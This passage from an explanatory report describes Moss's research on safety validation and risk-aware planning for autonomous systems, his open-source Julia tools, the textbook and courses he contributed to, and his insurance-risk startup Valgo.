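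The advantage is large in two of the problems, but in the third a plain grid does almost as well. The team also compared the full method, Bayesian safety validation, with ordinary Monte Carlo testing, which found no failures in about 250,000 runs of the first problem. Bayesian safety validation reached a stable answer in fewer than 1,000 runs on each of the three problems.

In another experiment, they switched off parts of the method and allowed only 90 runs on the problem with two square regions. Boundary refinement alone estimated the failure probability with an error of 94%, because it can keep refining one region and miss the other. The error was 4.4% with exploration alone and 3.6% with all three parts together, so most of the accuracy came from exploration. The other two parts were more useful for finding failures, which made up 30% of the runs with the full method and 4% with exploration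 alone.

The most important assumption behind the runway detector estimate is the model of what happens in service, and Moss and his co-authors stress that the estimate depends heavily on it. If the standard deviation of the approach angle were 0.75 degrees instead of 0.5, approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees would be about 17 times as common. The team suggested learning these distributions from flight records.

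The simulated images must also resemble real camera images. To check this, the team proposed flying some of the safe test points and comparing the results. The surrogate must also be accurate for conditions that nobody simulated. That is plausible with two variables, but weather, time of day, the aircraft's roll and different airports would add more variables. A grid with 500 values for each of six variables would have about 16 quadrillion points, so a larger problem needs a different way of sampling.

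Even a perfect estimate of the chance of missing the runway in one image would not give the chance of a failed landing, because the camera takes many images during an approach and other equipment may catch the error.

At the time of the study, Xwing was using the method to supplement its work on FAA certification. Neural networks fit badly into that process because DO-178C relies on written requirements, while a trained network's parameters come from data and can't be individually traced to a requirement. Moss worked on this problem with Jean-Guillaume Durand and Arthur Dubois in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), with Durand as first author and Moss as third. According to Moss's *Publications* list, the paper won the best-of-conference award at that year's Digital Avionics Systems Conference, as well as awards for its track and session.

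### Planning with a belief

Bayesian safety validation measures the risk of an existing system. In his PhD research, Moss also worked on systems that account for risk when choosing actions. His thesis, *Safe planning under uncertainty using surrogate models* (Moss, 2025; Stanford Digital Repository, record zg643rb0595), combines both lines of work. It also includes a way to run many planning calculations in parallel and a neural network that generates possible hidden states from partial observations.

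Mineral exploration shows why planning is hard in a POMDP. A company wants to know whether an underground ore body is worth mining. Each borehole costs money and reveals the ore quality at one spot, so the company must decide where to drill next and when to stop. A planner can look ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, where each branch leads to a new belief about the ore. But updating a belief takes a lot of computation, and the benefit of a borehole may appear only many steps later. To deal with this, earlier planners used rules of thumb that experts wrote for each problem.

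Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *BetaZero*, replaced those rules with a neural network. They adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining tree search with a network. BetaZero's network takes a summary of the belief, its mean and standard deviation, and gives two outputs. One is an estimate of the value of the belief, meaning the total reward the planner can expect from there, so the search can stop early instead of simulating to the end. The other is a probability for each action, which directs the search towards promising branches. At each fork, the search picks the action a with the largest

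Q(b, a) + c · P(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

where b is the belief, Q is the average result so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), P is the network's probability for the action, N counts visits and c sets how much the search explores. BetaZero runs many simulated episodes, trains the network on the results and repeats the process with the better network.

A standard test called LightDark shows the effect. A robot on a line must stop within one unit of zero, but it can see its position clearly only near a light at 10. The best plan is for the robot to move away from the goal toward the light, find its own position and then come back. It gains 100 points for stopping in the right place and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else, and rewards count for less the later they come. The table gives average scores over 100 runs, with standard errors.

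| Planner | LightDark | Mineral exploration |
|---|---|---|
| BetaZero | 16.8 ± 1.3 | 10.7 ± 2.3 |
| AdaOPS | 5.2 ± 1.8 | 3.3 ± 2.0 |
| LeTS-Drive, which also uses a trained network | 4.1 ± 5.5 | 3.2 ± 2.0 |
| POMCPOW with expert rules | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 9.4 ± 2.2 |
| POMCPOW without expert rules | −5.9 ± 5.8 | 5.4 ± 2.2 |
| Approximately the best possible | 15.0 ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 0.2 |

BetaZero is clearly better on LightDark. In mineral exploration, its lead over POMCPOW with expert rules is smaller than the margin of error, so it appears to have done about as well without being given those rules. It learned to drill where the ore was both uncertain and potentially valuable, as the rules recommend. Training for that problem took more than six hours, and Moss and colleagues say this may not be worthwhile where good rules already exist. On one version of another standard test, AdaOPS did about as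 well as BetaZero.

### Putting a limit on failure

BetaZero treats a failure as a large penalty in the reward, and someone has to choose its size. The planner takes risks if the penalty is too small and may achieve very little if it is too large. Aviation requirements usually specify a failure probability, and the penalty doesn't correspond directly to any particular one.

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, removed the penalty and set a limit on the failure probability instead. The planner looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while satisfying a chance constraint:

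maximise V^π(b₀) subject to P^π(at least one failure, now or later | b₀) ≤ Δ

Here b₀ is the starting belief, V^π is the expected total reward and Δ is the limit, such as 0.01. ConstrainedZero's network has a third output that predicts the probability of failure from a given belief. The network learns this from simulated episodes labeled with whether a failure followed.

During the search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability p with the network's prediction p′ for the future:

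total = p + δ · (1 − p) · p′

The factor δ controls how much future risk counts. If δ is 1, an immediate risk of 1% and a future risk of 2% give a total of 2.98%. The formula assumes that the two risks are independent.

ConstrainedZero adjusts the risk limit as it searches, because a fixed limit would sometimes rule out every action. The limit rises when an action's estimated risk is above it and falls by a smaller amount when the risk is below it. The planner never applies a limit stricter than Δ, and it always leaves at least one action available.

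The team tested this on LightDark, on a simplified version of ACAS X, and on a carbon storage problem. In carbon storage, an operator pumps carbon dioxide into porous rock deep underground and has to choose where to drill, what to measure, how fast to inject and when to stop. Any leak counted as a failure. The table shows how often each version failed in 100 runs.

| Problem | Limit Δ | ConstrainedZero | Same method with a fixed limit | Search without a trained network |
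|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

A fixed limit is much more dangerous than one the planner can relax, likely because when no action meets a fixed limit, the search scores every action zero, so a slightly risky action ranks the same as a terrible one. On LightDark, the team also ran BetaZero with penalties from 10 to 1,000, and none matched ConstrainedZero's combination of safety and reward. In collision avoidance, ConstrainedZero learned to hold off in much the same situations as the ACAS X table does.

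A hundred runs is too few to confirm that the planner meets a limit of 1%. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 5%, and even zero failures is consistent with a rate of about 3%. Showing that a collision avoidance system fails less than once in a million encounters would take far more testing.

The learned estimate also cannot guarantee safety. It is a prediction from simulated experience, and it may be badly wrong for beliefs that rarely came up in training. The network also receives only the mean and standard deviation of a belief. If a robot is known to be at one of two distant places, the mean lies between them, where the robot cannot be. The method for adjusting the limit is mathematically guaranteed to converge over time, but Moss and colleagues warn that results may still differ from the target because the planner relies on approximations.

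The team also tried choosing the action with the lowest predicted failure probability one step ahead. In carbon storage, this produced no leaks but earned no reward. On LightDark, it failed in 80% of runs. The failure estimate is useful as part of a search that looks further ahead, but choosing actions by it alone works poorly.

In the PhD thesis, Bayesian safety validation comes after planning, to estimate how often a learned policy fails. Moss and his co-authors had already tried the method on LightDark, where one kind of failure, never stopping, happened in only about 4 of every 10,000 ordinary runs. Their search produced this failure in about 9% of its runs and gave a steadier estimate of its probability from fewer runs. A check like this doesn't rely on the planner's prediction of its risk, but if it uses the simulator that trained the planner, it will miss any danger the simulator leaves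 out.

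## What has he made for others to use, and what is he doing now?

Moss has released code for many of his methods so that other people can run them on their own systems. He has also helped write a textbook and taught courses on safety validation, and since 2025 he has been building a company focused on it.

### A package for stress testing

To use AST, an engineer has to connect a simulator, a system under test and a search method. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) describes a Julia package that keeps these parts separate, so the engineer can test a new version of the system without rewriting the simulator, or try a different search method without changing the system or the simulator.

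Moss calls the simulator a "gray box" because it has to report only how probable each step was. The user defines a data type to hold the simulation and writes seven functions. For the two airliners from the start of this report, they would do the following:

| Function | Part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| environment | Simulator | Lists the disturbances, such as climb rates and altitude errors, with their probability distributions |
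| transition! | Simulator | Moves the encounter forward one step and returns how likely that step was |
| initialize! | System under test | Resets everything for a new encounter |
| evaluate! | System under test | Runs the collision avoidance computer and returns the likelihood, the miss distance and whether there was a failure |
| distance | System under test | Measures how far the aircraft are from a near mid-air collision |
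| isevent | System under test | Checks whether a near mid-air collision has happened |
| isterminal | System under test | Checks whether the encounter is over |

The package then turns the problem into an MDP, and the user picks a solver to run the search. The user can choose Monte Carlo tree search, the cross-entropy method, or random search as a baseline. Two deep reinforcement learning methods, TRPO and PPO, are also available. They train a neural network to choose disturbances and limit how much each round of training can change its behaviour. The package follows the conventions of POMDPs.jl, the Stanford laboratory's toolkit for decision problems, so users can add other solvers that follow the same conventions.

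The search can choose disturbances directly from their distributions, which gives finer control. It can also choose random seeds, which suits simulators too complicated to expose those distributions. Lee had already written a Julia package for AST, and Moss had contributed to a similar toolbox in Python. Moss wanted a version entirely in Julia because it would run faster and work with POMDPs.jl. Several older tools, such as S-TaLiRo and Breach, also search for failures but do not look for the most likely ones.

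Two smaller packages accompany his master's thesis. CrossEntropyVariants.jl contains the surrogate version of the cross-entropy method. The user supplies a function to minimise and a starting distribution, then runs the search with one line of code. In the thesis, Moss prints its code to show how closely it follows the pseudocode. That closeness was also his reason for writing the ACAS X specification in Julia. FailureRepresentation.jl contains the method that predicts which images a classifier will misread. To use it on another classifier, the user writes a function that returns that classifier's prediction for a given input.

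Few people appear to use the stress testing package. By May 2026 its repository had 16 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. The repository was last changed in February 2024, and Moss had made 166 of its 168 recorded changes. No other registered package depended on it, and its monthly download count was one. The laboratory's repositories for autonomous vehicle risk assessment and belief-state planning, which appear to hold the 2021 risk framework and BetaZero, had 16 and 24 stars respectively in Good First Issue's *sisl repositories*, and were last changed in 2023 and 2024. The laboratory's package for Bayesian networks had 230 stars.

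These counts don't include private use, since a company can copy the code and run it internally. The flight management system's developers were using the stress testing package in 2021. But other programmers have built little on it publicly, and anyone who starts using it now may have to update it first.

### Crux.jl

*Crux.jl* (Moss, Corso and Kochenderfer, March 2026) describes a more general library for deep reinforcement learning. Moss is the paper's first author, but Corso seems to have started the library, since its repository dates from November 2020 and was originally under his account.

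Many reinforcement learning methods differ in only a few lines of mathematics, but in large libraries those lines can be hard to find among the supporting code. Crux.jl splits training into parts, such as the policy, the store of past experience and the rule for updating the network, so that a researcher can change one part, keep the rest fixed and see what difference it makes. Two well-known methods, DQN and TD3, use the same solver, and each has its own short function to calculate the value that the network should learn to predict. Moss and colleagues write that this design does not sacrifice performance, but they give no timings against other libraries.

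The library also covers imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's demonstrations, and learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Another method trains a program while an adversary interferes with it, and one version of PPO supports constraints on what the program may do.

Crux.jl has more users than the stress testing package. It had 76 stars in January 2026, and Ecosyste.ms' *Crux.jl* records 217 downloads in a month. Other researchers have used it to plan energy-saving routes for drones in changing winds and to simplify integrals in particle physics. On the Julia forum, a user in the thread *What is the status of ReinforcementLearning.jl* reported that its PPO code worked well on a laptop and a remote server in the development version, but not in the latest official release.

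### Why he gives the tools away

The three packages from his master's work are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. In the thesis, Moss supports publishing code because it lets other researchers reproduce the results and lets engineers apply the methods to systems he never considered. He also argues that validation should be collaborative and non-competitive because "everyone wins when critical software is safer."

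The argument works well for methods. A search algorithm remains just as useful to one aircraft maker when another has it, and a safer aircraft also protects many people who never dealt with its maker. The argument is harder to apply to test results, because a list of failures in a commercial product could embarrass its maker or help a rival, even if publishing it would help other engineers avoid the same mistakes. He has made his tools open, as in the flight management study, but not necessarily the systems he tests with them.

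### The textbook

Moss is the fourth author of *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), after Kochenderfer, Katz and Corso. The textbook follows two others from Kochenderfer's group, Kochenderfer and Wheeler's *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) and a 2022 book on decision making.

Sources disagree about the date of *Algorithms for Validation*. Moss's own list of publications gives 2025, while the Crux.jl paper and Valgo's website give 2026. The difference probably comes from the free draft, which was already online as a PDF in July 2025. The series website still called the book a preview in May 2026. A bookseller lists the 442-page MIT Press hardback as due around 10 November 2026, and another retailer gave the same date for the e-book, so the published edition belongs to 2026.

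The book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. It starts with how to describe a system, its surroundings and its safety requirements in a common form, so that the same algorithms can test an aircraft, a car or a medical system. It then covers sampling-based methods, including methods for searching for failures and estimating their probability.

The next part covers formal methods, which Moss's own research has mostly left to others. Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach if its disturbances stay within stated limits. For the two airliners, the limits might be that altitude reports are never wrong by more than 100 feet and that the second aircraft never climbs faster than a certain rate. If none of the reachable states is a collision, a collision is impossible under those assumptions. The last topics are explaining why a system behaves as it does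 and monitoring it in service, for instance to detect conditions that its tests did not cover.

The 2025 JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* shows how these methods fit together. A PhD student from the Stanford laboratory applied them to two aircraft on a collision course, where errors in the observations could mislead the software steering one of them. The student wrote the safety requirement as a logical formula, searched for errors that would cause a collision, estimated the probability of failure and calculated the reachable states. The student also showed that the Julia tools could test a neural network written in Python.

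### Teaching

At Stanford, Moss was head teaching assistant for Decision Making Under Uncertainty, which covers MDPs and POMDPs, and Validation of Safety-Critical Systems, which covers the subject of the textbook. He also helped develop an introductory course called Building Trust in Autonomous Systems, and Stanford gave him its Centennial TA Award for his teaching. Valgo's launch post describes both Moss and Katz as teaching the validation course, but Katz was its lecturer.

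Moss's most widely available teaching is *Decision Making Under Uncertainty using POMDPs.jl*, a standalone online course for Julia Academy, which offers lessons in the Julia language. The course starts with MDPs and POMDPs, then covers particle filtering, which represents a belief as a large collection of guesses about the true state and keeps those that best fit each new observation. Later lessons cover reinforcement learning, imitation learning and black-box validation. Students watch lecture videos and use notebooks in which they can change the code and see the results. In its *Notes*, the website for Stanford's decision-making course recommends the Julia Academy course to current students.

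### Valgo

Moss is chief executive of Valgo, which he founded in 2025 with Katz, its chief technology officer, and Jon Qian, its president. Qian is an actuary who previously led acquisitions at the Japanese insurer Dai-ichi Life Holdings. The company joined the Winter 2026 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups and advises their founders. Y Combinator's *Valgo* lists a team of three.

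He may also still have a position at Stanford. On 23 November 2026, the *Our People* page of Stanford's Center for AI Safety listed Moss and Katz as postdoctoral scholars, with Moss working on risk assessment of autonomous systems. But Moss describes his Stanford research in the past tense, so the page may be out of date. The Crux.jl paper, submitted in September 2025, lists Stanford as his affiliation, which would fit a postdoctoral position after his PhD.

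Valgo's intended customers are insurers of "physical AI", such as autonomous trucks and robots. In its Y Combinator launch post, the company describes building probability models of routes, tasks and environments, then using simulations to estimate losses. It has not published the details, but actuaries have described this kind of calculation.

Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, estimate how many injury claims a fleet of robotaxis will face:

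injury claims = (miles driven / miles per collision) × share of collisions where the fleet is liable × chance that a liability claim involves an injury

The expected loss is the number of claims multiplied by their average cost. Because robotaxis have produced so few claims, the actuaries start with the average cost for ordinary commercial vehicles and adjust it. One adjustment is to multiply it by the square of the ratio of robotaxis' average speed to ordinary vehicles', since slower crashes cause fewer injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary injury claim costs $100,000 and that robotaxis average 20 miles per hour instead of 25. The multiplier is (20/25)² = 0.64, which gives $64,000, or $67,200 after 5% inflation.

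| Step | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in a year | 10 million | |
| Miles per collision | 200,000 | 50 collisions |
| Collisions where the fleet is at least partly liable | 30% | 15 liability claims |
| Liability claims that involve an injury | 20% | 3 injury claims |
| Average cost of an injury claim | $67,200 | $201,600 a year |

That comes to about two cents a mile. The insurer would then add property damage, its own expenses and a margin for uncertainty.

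Simulation could help with the middle rows by estimating how often the vehicles collide, and replaying each collision can suggest who was at fault. Otuteye and colleagues recommend considering simulated collisions and near misses until there are enough real ones. However, every error in the simulation carries through to the price. If the simulator makes collisions look half as common as they are, the estimated loss will also be half what it should be.

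Large court awards are another difficulty. A 1% chance each year of a $50 million award would add $500,000 to the expected annual loss, more than all ordinary injury claims combined. A simulator can show how hard a car hits a pedestrian, but not what a jury will award. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warns that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts.

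The calculation also usually treats claims as independent. Ordinary drivers make separate mistakes, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so one fault could cause many crashes. Otuteye and colleagues note this weakness. An insurer also has to look at the worst cases, as Moss's 2021 insurance project did.

### Do insurers really lack data?

Valgo's main selling point is that insurers cannot use past claims to price coverage for autonomous machines. Its website, *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, states that historical claims data for autonomous systems "doesn't exist". The launch post makes the slightly weaker claim that there are "nearly zero" records for autonomous trucks and robots, compared with more than 30 billion claims records for car insurance. The post gives no source for the 30 billion figure. That would be almost 90 claims for every person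 in the United States, so it probably counts something broader than individual accidents.

The actuaries broadly support the claim. They describe a "dearth of historical data" and add that even existing data may be a poor guide, because developers keep changing the software. This is a good argument for simulation, which lets a company test a new version before putting it on the road.

But some insurers do have data. Apollo, a Lloyd's of London insurer, first covered an autonomous vehicle in 2015. In a 2026 discussion hosted by the investment bank William Blair, Apollo's president, Chris Moore, described a per-mile pricing model built over the following decade. He said the company's data supported a reduction in collisions of up to 90% compared with human drivers. He acknowledged that Apollo still lacked "a huge amount of developed claims data", and that it mixes in losses from human drivers.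 Developed claims have had time to reach their likely final cost, which can take years when there are injury lawsuits. Apollo sells this insurance, and outsiders cannot check its results because it did not publish its figures.

"Doesn't exist" is therefore too strong for robotaxis, but it is closer to the truth for newer machines, such as household robots, and for insurers without access to Apollo's data. Apollo insures Uber's autonomous vehicle platform, and the head of Apollo's parent company said in the same discussion that no other insurer receives Uber's data. An insurer trying to enter this market would have a good reason to buy estimates from a company like Valgo.

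Other insurers are already moving ahead without such estimates. Waymo and Allianz have formed a partnership covering insurance, claims and safety research, starting in Germany (Browning, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, 2026). By October, insurers were pricing robots by the day and robotaxis by the mile (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). In November, Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux launched cover for humanoid robots in British homes (Beinsure, *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance*, 2026). Large operators such as Waymo can share their data directly with an insurer, so Valgo's best opportunities may be with smaller developers and newer kinds of machine.

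There is little public evidence yet of how Valgo is doing. VCBacked's *Valgo*, an entry in a start-up database, lists $500,000 in funding, announced in March 2026, and names Y Combinator as an investor. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public records of customers, insurance policies based on its estimates, or comparisons of its predictions with real losses. Such a comparison would be the most useful evidence. An insurer could ask Valgo to predict a fleet's losses for the coming year and then compare the prediction with the claims, although predictions about rare, expensive crashes would take much longer to check.

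Selling risk estimates is consistent with Moss's case for open tools. The MIT licence allows commercial use, and Valgo promotes published research and the textbook on its website alongside its services. Insurance could also spread the benefits of validation by giving developers a reason to pay for testing, since those who can show their robots are safer may pay lower premiums.

Whether Valgo should share the failures it finds is less clear. If its simulations found a dangerous weakness in one company's delivery robot, other companies' robots might have it too. The principle in Moss's thesis would be a reason to warn those companies, but the customer might want to keep the weakness secret. Insurers also compete on what they know about risk, which is why Apollo's exclusive access to Uber's data is valuable. Valgo could keep a customer's data private and still publish its own methods, or describe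 common failures without naming the customer. It has not publicly committed to either.
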